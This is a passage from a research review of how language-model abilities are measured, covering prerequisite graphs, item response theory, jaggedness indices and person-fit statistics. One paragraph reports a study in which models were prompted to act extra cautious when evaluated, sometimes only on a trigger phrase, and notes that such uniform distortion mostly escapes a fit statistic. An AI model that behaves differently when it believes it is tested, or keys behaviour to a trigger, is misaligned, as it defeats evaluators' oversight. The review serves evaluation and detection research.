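Cui and colleagues ran two further tests. In the *context test*, they put three solved examples before a question and measured the change in accuracy. If models organise mathematics by prerequisites, they argue, examples of the prerequisites should help more than other examples. Instead, examples of the same skill or with similar wording usually helped most, and random ones often did as well as prerequisites. Prerequisite examples changed accuracy by −0.56 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, +0.70 for Qwen2.5-32B and +0.50 for Qwen3-80B, or between seven and ten of the 1,417 questions for each model.

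This result is weak evidence on whether prerequisites hold. A model that can already add gains nothing from seeing three worked additions, and knowledge space theory doesn't cover reminders. This test had no comparison with students either.

The *overlap coefficient* asks whether stronger test-takers can do everything that weaker ones can, whatever the order of skills. For two states K and L it is

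overlap = |K ∩ L| / min(|K|, |L|)

so it equals 1 if the smaller state lies wholly inside the larger. Cui and colleagues then subtract the stronger test-taker's accuracy and divide by the remaining room. This is the same correction for chance as in the table above, though they did not apply it to the prerequisite ratio. GPT-4.1 mini and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 after correction. That means GPT-4.1 mini solved about 91 per cent of the questions that Sonnet 4.6 had solved, where chance alone would give 85.

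The three student groups, by contrast, overlapped almost perfectly. But these are majority states, each averaged over roughly 5,400 students. If every student slips at random on one question in five, those slips almost never change the majority answer, whereas a slip in a single model's single answer isn't averaged out. It would be fairer to compare individual students with individual models, or groups with groups.

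### Problems tested with their own steps

Tests that pair a problem with a harder one containing it don't need a curriculum or a labeller to establish which comes first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, built 732 such pairs. In one pair, the easy question gives the number of houses and the bedrooms in each, and asks for the total number of bedrooms. The hard version adds the number of windows in each bedroom and asks for the total number of windows. GPT-4 drafted the hard versions and human annotators corrected them.

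Their *consistency score* is the chance of solving the easy question given success on the hard one. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the easy and hard questions of pair i,

consistency = Σ P(a<sub>i</sub>)P(b<sub>i</sub>) / Σ P(b<sub>i</sub>)

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, averaging 92.2 per cent over mathematics, programming and following instructions. Here too accuracy is the baseline:

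| GPT-4 Turbo | Accuracy on easy questions | Consistency score | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.16 |
| Programming | 85.5% | 88.1% | 0.18 |
| Following instructions | 84.2% | 91.8% | 0.48 |

The gain is only 0.16 even in mathematics, where the easy problem is a step in solving the hard one, so the low gains in Cui and colleagues' study seem less alarming. Once a model solves nearly all the easy questions, its remaining errors may be mostly slips, and a slip on one question has little to do with success on another. Yang and colleagues say that people would score 100 per cent apart from carelessness, but they tested no people, and much of what the score measures in strong models is carelessness.

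Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, also checked the order by following small and medium-sized models, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through their initial training. They built composite tasks by chaining simple ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into "RUNNING", and recorded when each task first passed a fixed accuracy threshold. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite passed the threshold no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it passed before one of them, and in three before both. The models mostly followed the order, but the 22 exceptions (29 per cent) are too many for an evaluator to rely on it without checking.

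The three strongest exceptions all involve taking a word's first letter. A single letter is easier to get right than a whole word, and a model can produce it with only a rough idea of the intermediate word. That doesn't explain why the models succeeded at these composites before the plain first-letter task, so some of the exceptions may be measurement noise.

### Supplying the missing step

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, tested whether the steps matter to the result. They split ten tasks with images or video into 46 steps and gave them to 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and models from the Gemini family. For each step that depends on earlier ones, they measured accuracy with and without the correct answers to the earlier steps in the prompt.

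| Kind of step | Without help | With correct earlier steps | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.59 | 0.80 | 51% |
| Spatial | 0.56 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Temporal | 0.46 | 0.61 | 28% |
| Cognitive | 0.41 | 0.72 | 54% |

Reasoning looks like the models' weakest skill when they work without help, but it is their second strongest, after perception, when they are given the earlier steps. More than half of the reasoning failures therefore began in those earlier steps, as one would expect from a prerequisite graph. For example, a model that misjudges where the camera stood can't put the pictures in order.

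Most of the prerequisites had little effect, though. In one task with six steps, supplying the second step alone raised accuracy on the final step from 0.27 to 0.65, which is 52 per cent of the possible improvement. Across the tasks, supplying the single most useful step gave 84 per cent of the benefit of supplying all of them. The most useful step was rarely the one the models did worst on. For tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the weakest one gave only 36 per cent of the full benefit, compared with 76 per cent for the most useful one. An evaluator who finds that a model failed both a composite task and one of its steps therefore can't assume that failing the step caused the model to fail the task.

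*Wrong* answers to the earlier steps also helped, in a way that is awkward for inferred credit. They lowered every model's accuracy on perception and spatial steps, but in 10 of the 12 models they raised it on cognitive ones. Perhaps even a wrong answer points the model to the question it should be considering. Whatever the reason, a model can reach the right conclusion with a false intermediate answer in front of it, so its success is not proof that it could do the intermediate step. (The size of the benefit from correct answers is also a little generous, because Hu and colleagues drew some of them on the images as boxes or paths, while the wrong answers were text only.)

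Other failures of composition are consistent with prerequisite order, since a test-taker can have everything a skill requires without having the skill. In *Classroom Final Exam* (2026), a model solved about 80 to 90 per cent of the individual steps of course problems when given the question, the preceding steps and the next sub-question, but it failed many of the whole problems. Errors build up over several steps, and a model working on a whole problem isn't told which step comes next. *Composition Collapse* (2026) considers only cases in which a model reliably knew every fact involved. The models still often failed to combine the facts, and failure rates differed by up to 66 percentage points between task structures with the same number of steps.

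The reverse pattern does break an order, at least one that teachers rely on. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models and 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but then often failed to recognise examples of them or produce their own. This breaks an implication observed in students, that someone who can explain an idea well can usually apply it, and examiners have long given credit on that basis. The models did not miss a prerequisite, because nobody needs to classify a poem's rhymes in order to recite the definition of a rhyme scheme.

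### A later skill that needs only part of an earlier one

One reason a model might have a later skill but lack the earlier one is that the later skill uses only part of the earlier one. Tsiokos (2026) built a small artificial task to study this in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* Each round shows a board with four weights placed in any of five slots. The lower-level task is to add up the weights in every slot. The higher-level task is to predict what kind of board comes next, which depends on earlier boards and on the total in slot 1 alone.

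Tsiokos trained networks of about 40,000 parameters on the higher-level task only, then tested which totals a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, could recover. The probe was right about slot 1 on 97 to 98 per cent of new boards, compared with 26 to 37 per cent before the networks were trained. For the other four slots, its accuracy fell to between 5 and 10 per cent, from between 24 and 37 per cent before training. When Tsiokos changed the higher-level task to include questions about any slot, the probe could recover all five totals, with 88 to 95 per cent accuracy.

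An evaluator who treated "adding up the slots" as a prerequisite would credit the first set of networks with five totals on the evidence of one. This would not contradict the theory, because the true prerequisite is only the total in slot 1, which the networks have learned. The evaluator would have defined the earlier skill too broadly. School prerequisite graphs contain many skills this broad, such as arithmetic, only part of which is needed for percentage problems.

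The networks also performed unevenly within the part they had learned. In a later version of the experiment, one network misjudged 58 of the 24,435 possible boards, another misjudged 328, and a third misjudged 87. In almost all of these, the slot 1 total was close to one of the cut-offs that decide the prediction. Average error was tiny throughout, so a tester who sampled boards at random would probably have missed the problem.

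Further training on the higher skill could also destroy the lower one. Tsiokos started with networks that computed the totals perfectly and trained them on prediction alone. After a single update, three networks computed the totals correctly on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test sequences. When the training also continued to reward correct totals, three networks were still right on at least 24,419 of the 24,435 boards at the end. If something similar happens in language models, easier skills most need retesting when a model has just improved at a hard one.

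That assumption is very uncertain. The networks are very small, each condition had only three runs, and the probe's class weighting explains part of the fall in readability for the unused slots. A more flexible probe still recovered those totals about 38 per cent of the time. A probe also measures what someone can read out of a network, which differs from what the network can do when asked. Language models learn from text containing both plain sums and problems that use them, so they don't have to learn arithmetic as a by-product of something harder.

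## How far all models share one order of difficulty

If all language models found the same items hard, evaluators could learn the order of difficulty from earlier models and might not need a prerequisite graph. Several studies suggest that results follow one main pattern, while others find them too uneven for a single order. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most studies in the first group compare models with each other, which reveals little about the order of the items.

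### Models that lead on one benchmark tend to lead on others

Epoch AI checked whether 17 benchmarks rank models in the same order. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 put about 77 per cent of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated benchmarks.

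Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's results for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* gives this wide range of models as one reason for high correlations on benchmarks where current models differ, such as FrontierMath. A buyer choosing among this year's models will probably find less agreement.

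Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, measured the shared pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variance between models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one combination accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for human intelligence tests. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the share fell to 77 per cent, still above the human range.

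Krakauer also argues that this general factor is weakening as models specialise, but the evidence is weak. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, and a sample that small would give about 60 per cent on average even if scores on the four benchmarks were completely unrelated.

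Krakauer's other evidence is that, with the first component removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. The average had to be near −0.25 because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, which makes each model's leftover scores add up to about zero. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59).

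### One index can contain several orders

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns results from 39 benchmarks into one number per model. A single dimension fits those results well, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The main pattern left over is the "Claudiness" of the title, named after Anthropic's Claude models. The index applies the two-parameter curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks, so each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. Because α varies, a single capability number per model doesn't imply a single order of difficulty, as two invented benchmarks show:

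| | Benchmark A (D = 1, α = 0.5) | Benchmark B (D = 0, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability −1 | 27% | 12% |
| Model with capability 1 | 50% | 88% |

B is harder than A for the weaker model but easier than A for the stronger one. The order of difficulty is the same for every model only if all the slopes are equal. The order can also differ between models for single items whose curves have different slopes, as in ATLAS and Fluid Benchmarking.

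*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a different objection, that distances on the index have no fixed meaning. They depend on the assumed curve and on every benchmark having a curve of the same basic shape. The order of the models depends less on these assumptions, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking. The essay adds that people design benchmarks to separate current models, so the scale partly reflects what they chose to measure.

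### ZipBench's thresholds

*ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for shortening benchmarks, assumes that a model solves items up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. To check this, Huang and colleagues arranged the items of MMLU, MMLU-Pro, HellaSwag and WinoGrande from easy to hard and plotted the success rates of 20 models. Each model did well on the easy items, dropped off around a threshold and did badly on the rest. For stronger models, the threshold came at harder items. Huang and colleagues conclude that, apart from noise, a stronger model solves every item that a weaker one solves.

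They had learned the difficulty order from language models' answers, however. Their formula for the chance that model i solves item j is

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a<sub>i</sub> · b<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

where r<sub>j</sub> is the item's difficulty, and a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>j</sub> are lists of five numbers describing the model and the item. The fitting procedure estimates all of these from right and wrong answers, so an item that most models fail tends to get a high r<sub>j</sub>. If we sort items by how many of 20 models failed them, the average success curve of those same models has to fall, even if they answered at random. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the 20 models they plotted were among those that set the order. If they were, the falling curves are weak evidence. If they weren't, the curves do suggest that an order learned from some models carries over to others.

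Even then, the curves couldn't show that stronger models solve everything weaker ones do, because each curve is a moving average over neighbouring items. Suppose two models both solve the 40 easiest of 100 items and fail the 40 hardest. One model solves the odd-numbered items among the middle 20, and the other solves the even-numbered ones. Their smoothed curves look almost identical, at 100 per cent, then 50, then 0, although the models disagree on every item in the middle.

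If all models shared one order of difficulty, two with the same score would solve nearly the same items, but real models can disagree far more than this. In Luo and colleagues' example, the Phi and DeepSeek models had almost equal scores on BIG-Bench Hard but disagreed on 2,158 items. That is only about a quarter fewer than the roughly 2,834 disagreements expected if their answers were unrelated. Typical pairs may agree more.

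BIG-Bench Hard also mixes many kinds of task. Huang and colleagues accept that a benchmark split evenly between language and mathematics would break their assumption. When a benchmark reports several scores, they shorten it separately for each one.

### Some subjects fit one scale better than others

In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) looked for a single dimension within each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using results from about 6,500 models. For most models, the data gave the probability the model assigned to the correct option, instead of just whether its answer was right.

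| Subject | Variance explained by the first component | Size of first component relative to second |
|---|---|---|
| High school psychology | 64% | 12.7 |
| High school government and politics | 63% | 10.8 |
| Abstract algebra | 26% | 1.7 |
| High school mathematics | 21% | 1.9 |

The percentages don't directly show how many abilities a subject involves. When Takayama and Shimizu simulated test-takers with exactly one ability, the first component explained 100 per cent of the variance in the probabilities of a correct answer, but only 49 per cent of the variance in right-or-wrong answers. It is fairer to compare subjects with each other, because they all use the same data format, and one scale describes psychology much better than it describes mathematics.

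The low figures for mathematics may reflect guessing as well as separate skills. Of the 270 high school mathematics items, 121 did not separate stronger models from weaker ones. A model that can't solve the problems may favour one option letter, so it would tend to get items with the same correct letter all right or all wrong. The strongest models of late 2026 may produce a different pattern, but an evaluator should check each subject before scoring it on a single scale.

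### Difficulty scales that don't depend on the models

A component can only capture abilities on which the tested models differ. If every model can add, or none can, the analysis can't detect addition as an ability. For this reason, the ADeLe Team objects to deriving a list of abilities from models' scores in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026). The team notes that three earlier studies found one, two and three underlying factors, and attributes the differences to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

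ADeLe instead defines the abilities in advance. It has 18 *demand scales*, including attention, comprehension, several kinds of reasoning, and knowledge of different fields. Expert-written rubrics describe each level of demand, so a rater can place an item on a scale without seeing any model's answers. The team then plots each model's success rate against the level of demand.

These curves don't have ZipBench's circularity, because the models' answers played no part in placing the items. The team concludes that models can reason up to a point, and that this point differs between models. That resembles a shared order on one scale, but items have no single order across 18 scales, because one question may demand little knowledge and a lot of reasoning while another demands the reverse.

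The demand levels also help to predict which items a model will pass. Given one item that a model passed and one that it failed, both from tasks held out of the predictor's training, a predictor based on the scales gave the passed item the higher chance of success about 80 per cent of the time. This is the average for 15 models, which ranged from 73 to 85 per cent. The models were old, and the strongest was OpenAI's o1.

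ADeLe may also explain why benchmarks in different categories correlate. It compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are said to measure with the abilities their items require. For nine of them, including versions of the LSAT and SAT admission tests, the two sets of abilities did not overlap. Benchmarks with different names may therefore be testing some of the same abilities.

### Why models can agree with each other and still surprise people

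The ADeLe Team calls it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged. The two beliefs are compatible if all models are uneven in the same way, as in these invented scores:

| | Graduate-level science | Counting objects in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% |
| Model B | 65% | 25% |
| Model C | 90% | 45% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1, and a single component would account for nearly all the variance. Yet every model does worse at counting, which most people find easier. Swapping the two columns would leave the correlation at 1, so it shows that models that do better on one test also do better on the other, but not which test is harder.

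A high correlation between benchmarks also does not show that a single model's answers follow an order item by item. Suppose model C has a 90 per cent chance on every science question, model A has a 40 per cent chance, and each answer is independent of the others. Two long science tests would then rank the models identically. But after model C solves a hard question, its chance on any other question is still 90 per cent. The answer informs the evaluator only while the model's overall level is uncertain. High correlations between benchmarks are therefore compatible with the finding by Cui and colleagues that success on a later mathematics question revealed little about its prerequisites.

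### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness by comparison with people. People are also better at some things than others, so they count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern. Their measures, proposed at Google DeepMind, are:

- The *jaggedness profile* lists, for each task, how far the model is from the human average: z = (x − μ) / σ. Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. A limit, such as 3 in either direction, stops one extreme result from dominating.
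- The *jaggedness index* J is the standard deviation of the z values: J = √(Σ(z − z̄)² / N), where z̄ is their average and N is the number of tasks.
- The *temporal trend* is the change in J from one model generation to the next.

They also suggest comparing the profile that benchmarks measure with the one users perceive. A large difference could mean that users struggle to prompt the model well, or that the benchmarks don't resemble real tasks.

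The worked example uses AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Humans average 6.24 correct answers on AIME (standard deviation 3.5) and 64.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 (standard deviation 22.8). This report adds the last two rows below, which apply the same formula to extreme scores.

| | AIME score | Puzzle score | z, AIME | z, puzzles | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
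| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 41% | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 75% | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Everything right | 15 | 100% | 2.50 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Everything wrong | 0 | 0% | −1.78 | −2.82 | 0.52 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average z is 0.49 and both values are about 1.50 away from it, so J is 1.50. J is 0.60 lower for Gemini 3 Pro, mainly because that model did so much better on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within two questions of a perfect score on AIME, which left little room for improvement there.

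The added rows show why J has to be read together with the average z. A model that gets everything wrong has a lower J than Gemini 3 Pro, and a model that gets everything right still has a J of 0.47.

J also depends on which people the model is compared with. The AIME figures come from competition entrants. If ordinary adults were the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z value for mathematics would probably reach the limit of 3, which would raise its J to 2.01.

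J compares average levels on whole tasks, so a model with a J of 0 could still fail easy items and pass hard ones within each task. It also doesn't show whether models differ from one another in more than one way. Krakauer measures that with *effective dimensionality*:

d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λ values are the variances of the principal components. If one component accounts for everything, d is 1, and if five benchmarks have five equally large components, d is 5. For Krakauer's 19 models it was 1.23, or 1.61 after removing the time trend. In the invented table, d would be close to 1 even though all three models look very jagged to people. An evaluator could learn that shared pattern from models A and B and use it to predict model C.

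### A gap that nearly closed in eight months

A pattern learned from earlier models is useful only while new models follow it. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation introduced *ARC-AGI-3*, a benchmark of interactive, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. Humans could solve all the environments, while the leading AI models scored below 1 per cent.

In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard set-up and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports 79 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard set-up.

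Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the benchmark. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November 2026. Other gaps may close more slowly, because the designers of these benchmarks looked for tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI, and publishing those tasks gave developers a clear target.

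An evaluator who calibrated an ability scale in March would have rated nearly every ARC-AGI-3 environment among the hardest items. In November, a model that solved those environments would have had a higher predicted chance of success on every other item, including ones on which it had not improved. From the March results, the evaluator might also have assumed that any model able to solve ARC-AGI-3 could do everything that had been easier for earlier models.

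Overall scores seem to carry over to stronger models better than this. Huang and colleagues used only weaker models to build shortened benchmarks that predicted the total scores of stronger ones to within 3.2 percentage points on average. But a predicted total can be right even if the model passes different items from the ones predicted.

A difficulty order therefore describes the models used to learn it, and evaluators should record those models and their release dates. To test whether the order still holds, they can learn it from models released before some date and use it to predict later models' answers to each item. A prerequisite is more likely to last when the later skill requires the earlier one, because a model with the later skill will then have the earlier one even if both become easy. It fails if models can acquire the later skill without the earlier one.

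## What goes wrong when the order fails, and how to catch it

Suppose a model can read a table (b), work out percentages (c) and find a percentage change (d), but fails plain arithmetic (a) and can't handle growth over several rows (e). Its true state is {b, c, d}. The sales-table graph excludes that state because it makes arithmetic a prerequisite for percentages. An adaptive test built on the graph can't report {b, c, d} however the model answers, and it may report another state with high confidence.

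### A confident wrong profile

With eight equally likely states and error rates of 0.1, the half-split rule selects questions on c, d and e. The model has a 73 per cent chance of answering all three as its true state predicts, with c and d right and e wrong. If it does, the estimated probability of mastery is above 0.8 or below 0.2 for every skill, so the test stops.

| Answers so far | a | b | c | d | e |
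|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c right, d right, e wrong | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Then one failure on a | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Then a second failure on a | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Then a third failure on a | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| True state | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The reported profile is {a, b, c, d}. Four of its five verdicts are correct, but the tester is most confident in the wrong one. This error is *false credit*, a skill reported as mastered that the model doesn't have.

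Asking more questions chosen by the same rule wouldn't expose the mistake. Every allowed state that contains d also contains a, so a is always at least as probable as d. Once the probability of d is above 0.5, some other skill is always closer to 0.5 than a, so the tester never asks about arithmetic.

Suppose the evaluator asks about arithmetic anyway and the model fails. The probability that the model has the skill drops only to 0.86, because a slip is the most likely explanation within the graph. Skill d is now the only undecided one, so the half-split rule selects it again, and another right answer there puts arithmetic back at 0.98. ALEKS can produce the same result. Cosyn and colleagues note that a student's final state may include an item the student answered incorrectly, in which case the program treats the wrong answer as a careless error. If the sales-table test used the ALEKS factors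 of 35 for a right answer and 5 for a wrong one, the model would have to fail arithmetic five times in a row before the probability that it has the skill fell below one half.

With error rates of 0.1, three failures are enough, but they lead to a different mistake, *false denial*, which means reporting a skill as absent when the model has it. The only allowed states without arithmetic are ∅ and {b}, and neither contains c or d, so a tester who concludes that the model can't add must also dismiss its right answers on percentages and percentage change as lucky guesses.

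The tester's mistake depends on which questions are asked. If the first question is on arithmetic and the half-split rule chooses the rest, the model fails a, passes b and fails a again. The test then stops and reports {b}, with a probability of 0.86. When the test began with percentages, the same model got credit for four skills, though it answered exactly as its true state predicts in both tests.

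A longer, balanced test doesn't help either. After two questions on each skill, all answered as the true state predicts, the probability of {a, b, c, d} is 0.96 and the probability that the model has mastered arithmetic is 0.99, even though it failed both arithmetic questions. Doignon and Falmagne state a theorem that the probability of the true state approaches 1 as the test goes on, but it applies only if the true state is in the structure. Otherwise, a balanced test settles on the allowed state that best fits the answers.

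Nobody could spot the problem by reading the profile. Eppstein explains that the assessment never gives a later skill a higher probability than its prerequisite, so the set of skills it returns is always an allowed state. Even if half of the models tested had a later skill without its prerequisite, none of their profiles would show it.

### Two models at one point on a scale

An ability scale can hide the same kind of failure, even though it has no forbidden states. Suppose two models answer 100 items, 20 at each of five difficulty levels, and the tester uses the one-parameter curve.

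| Difficulty | Expected right answers at ability 0 | Orderly model | Jagged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 17.6 | 18 | 10 |
| −1 | 14.6 | 15 | 10 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 10 |

Both models answered 50 items correctly, so both get an ability estimate of 0, with a standard error of 0.24. The standard error depends on the items and the estimate, not on which answers were right. An estimate of 0 predicts success on about nine in ten of the easiest items. The orderly model performs as predicted, but the jagged model fails half of them.

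An adaptive test can do worse, because the jagged model gets half of its questions right at any difficulty. If it passes the first few by chance, the tester moves to harder items. The model passes half of those too, as the curve predicts for a model of higher ability, so its later answers don't tend to correct the estimate. If the tester starts from an average ability and has items at every difficulty, the reported standard error after 100 questions would be about 0.2, but estimates from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.9.

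An easy check for either kind of test is to run it twice from different starting questions. If the two results differ by more than their stated uncertainty allows, the assumed order is probably wrong somewhere. Agreement is weaker evidence that the order is right, because the same mistake can affect both runs.

Real models can also match in ability but differ in their answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks, where "ability" mostly means refusing harmful requests or answering truthfully. For 41 pairs of models, a 40-item test could not separate the two on any benchmark, yet those pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of 5,067 items. Some of this disagreement is noise, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same item.

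The usual statistics for an ability scale may not reveal a problem. *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception* (Benton, 2021) used real students' answers to 159 examinations to simulate adaptive tests half as long as the originals. A half-length adaptive test was as reliable as a random 81 per cent of the original examination, according to figures that assume the curves are correct. But it predicted the students' results in other examinations only as well as a random 69 per cent would. Even so, 152 of the 159 data sets passed a standard check of overall fit. Benton also included only examinations that appeared to measure a single ability, a condition that many AI benchmarks wouldn't meet.

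### Checking whether a model fits the scale

A *person-fit statistic* measures how surprising a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given their estimated ability. The simplest counts *Guttman errors*, which are pairs of items where the test-taker fails the easier one and passes the harder one. In the table, the orderly model has 249 and the jagged model 1,000. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* describes this count as easy to understand but possibly insensitive to subtler misfit.

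The most popular alternative, l<sub>z</sub>, uses the probabilities from the fitted curves. Let x<sub>i</sub> be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p<sub>i</sub> be the predicted chance of success on item i. The log-likelihood of the whole pattern is

l<sub>0</sub> = Σ [x<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub> + (1 − x<sub>i</sub>) ln(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)]

and l<sub>z</sub> is the distance from its expected value, in standard deviations:

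l<sub>z</sub> = (l<sub>0</sub> − E(l<sub>0</sub>)) / √Var(l<sub>0</sub>)

A large negative l<sub>z</sub> means the answers are much less likely than expected for a model of that ability. Here the orderly model's l<sub>z</sub> is 0.5 and the jagged model's is −8.0.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the statistic on language models whose results they had deliberately distorted. A prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs this applied to every item, in others only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The cut-off was set to flag 10 per cent of ordinary models. On a 196-item test, the statistic flagged 90 per cent of the runs with one altered category and 97 per cent of those with a trigger, but only 35 per cent of those where the model was more cautious throughout. A uniformly more cautious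 model looks like an ordinary model at another point on the scale. Person-fit statistics are good at finding local distortions, which resemble an unexpected gap in one skill.

That was a fixed test with every item answered. An adaptive test removes the evidence that l<sub>z</sub> depends on, because it avoids items that are very easy or very hard for the model. If the predicted chance of success is 0.5, a right answer and a wrong one are equally likely, so neither is surprising. Suppose the jagged model answers 30 items and the tester accepts a 5 per cent rate of false alarms. If the items cover all five difficulties evenly, l<sub>z</sub> flags the model about 97 per cent of the time. The rate falls to about 20 per cent if all the items lie within half a unit of the model's estimated ability.

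Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, found a similar drop in detection in simulations of a 121-item test. They simulated test-takers with an ability of 1 and replaced their answers to 18 items with mostly wrong ones. l<sub>z</sub> detected 90 per cent of the altered patterns when item difficulties ran from −2.7 to 2.7, 14 per cent when they ran from 0 to 2.7, and under 4 per cent when they ran from 1 to 2.7.

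The statistic is also weaker because it uses an estimate of ability. Unexpected failures lower the estimate, which makes those failures look less unexpected. Armstrong and colleagues found that, for test-takers of average ability, detection fell from 84 to 53 per cent when they used the estimate instead of the true value. The usual cut-offs are also inaccurate. As *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) recounts, Snijders showed in 2001 that l<sub>z</sub> does not follow a standard bell curve when ability is estimated. An evaluator needs either Snijders's correction or cut-offs from simulation.

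### Checks designed for adaptive tests

van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2001), in *CUSUM-Based Person-Fit Statistics for Adaptive Testing*, proposed running sums because the known distributions of older person-fit statistics do not hold for adaptive tests. (Partial credit may change this. In simulations with items scored in several grades, van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (2000), in *Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items*, found that l<sub>z</sub> stayed close to the standard bell curve.) After item k of an N-item test, the tester calculates T<sub>k</sub> = (x<sub>k</sub> − p<sub>k</sub>)/N and updates two sums that start at zero:

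C<sup>+</sup><sub>k</sub> = max(0, C<sup>+</sup><sub>k−1</sub> + T<sub>k</sub>)

C<sup>−</sup><sub>k</sub> = min(0, C<sup>−</sup><sub>k−1</sub> + T<sub>k</sub>)

The first grows during a run of unexpected successes, and the second falls during a run of unexpected failures. If either passes a limit the tester sets by simulation, the pattern counts as misfitting.

Running sums detect streaks, such as a model failing six arithmetic questions in a row. But an adaptive test with balanced topics scatters those six questions among others, and correct answers in between keep bringing the sum back towards zero. Language models' gaps may follow topics, so an evaluator could sort the answers by topic after the test and calculate the sums in that order.

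Checking errors topic by topic also works for skill profiles. In the balanced test of ten questions, the profile {a, b, c, d} explains the answers with two slips. If each question has a 10 per cent chance of error, two or more errors occur 26 per cent of the time, so the total is unremarkable. But both slips are on arithmetic, and a model with that skill would fail both questions only 1 per cent of the time. Meijer's *Robustness of person-fit decisions in computerized adaptive testing* likewise adds local checks to the overall statistics, because a verdict of "fits" or "misfits" may not be enough to diagnose the cause.

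All of these checks compare a model with what the fitted scale or graph predicts. If the evaluator learned the item difficulties from language models that all miscount objects in pictures, the counting items will have high difficulties, and another model that miscounts will fit the scale. Person-fit statistics therefore flag uneven abilities only when they are unusual among the models used to fit the scale, however surprising people find them.

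### Checking whether the items share an order

A *scalability coefficient* turns the question round and asks whether an item, or a pair of items, follows the order across many models. The classic one is Loevinger's H, which compares the number of Guttman errors with the number expected by chance:

H = 1 − observed errors / expected errors

H is 1 if no model solves the harder item but fails the easier one. In the earlier example of 100 models, three solved B but failed A, which is the number expected by chance, so H is 0. If only two had done so, H would be 0.33. With very easy items or few models, H is too unstable to use for deciding whether to keep an arrow.

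Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measure how much of the variation in one item's results a rising function of another item's results can explain. They make this figure negative if the two items move in opposite directions, then average it over all the other items to get the item's coefficient. On three AI benchmarks with known faulty items, a randomly chosen faulty item had a lower coefficient than a randomly chosen sound one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. The method still did well with only 50 models and 200 items.

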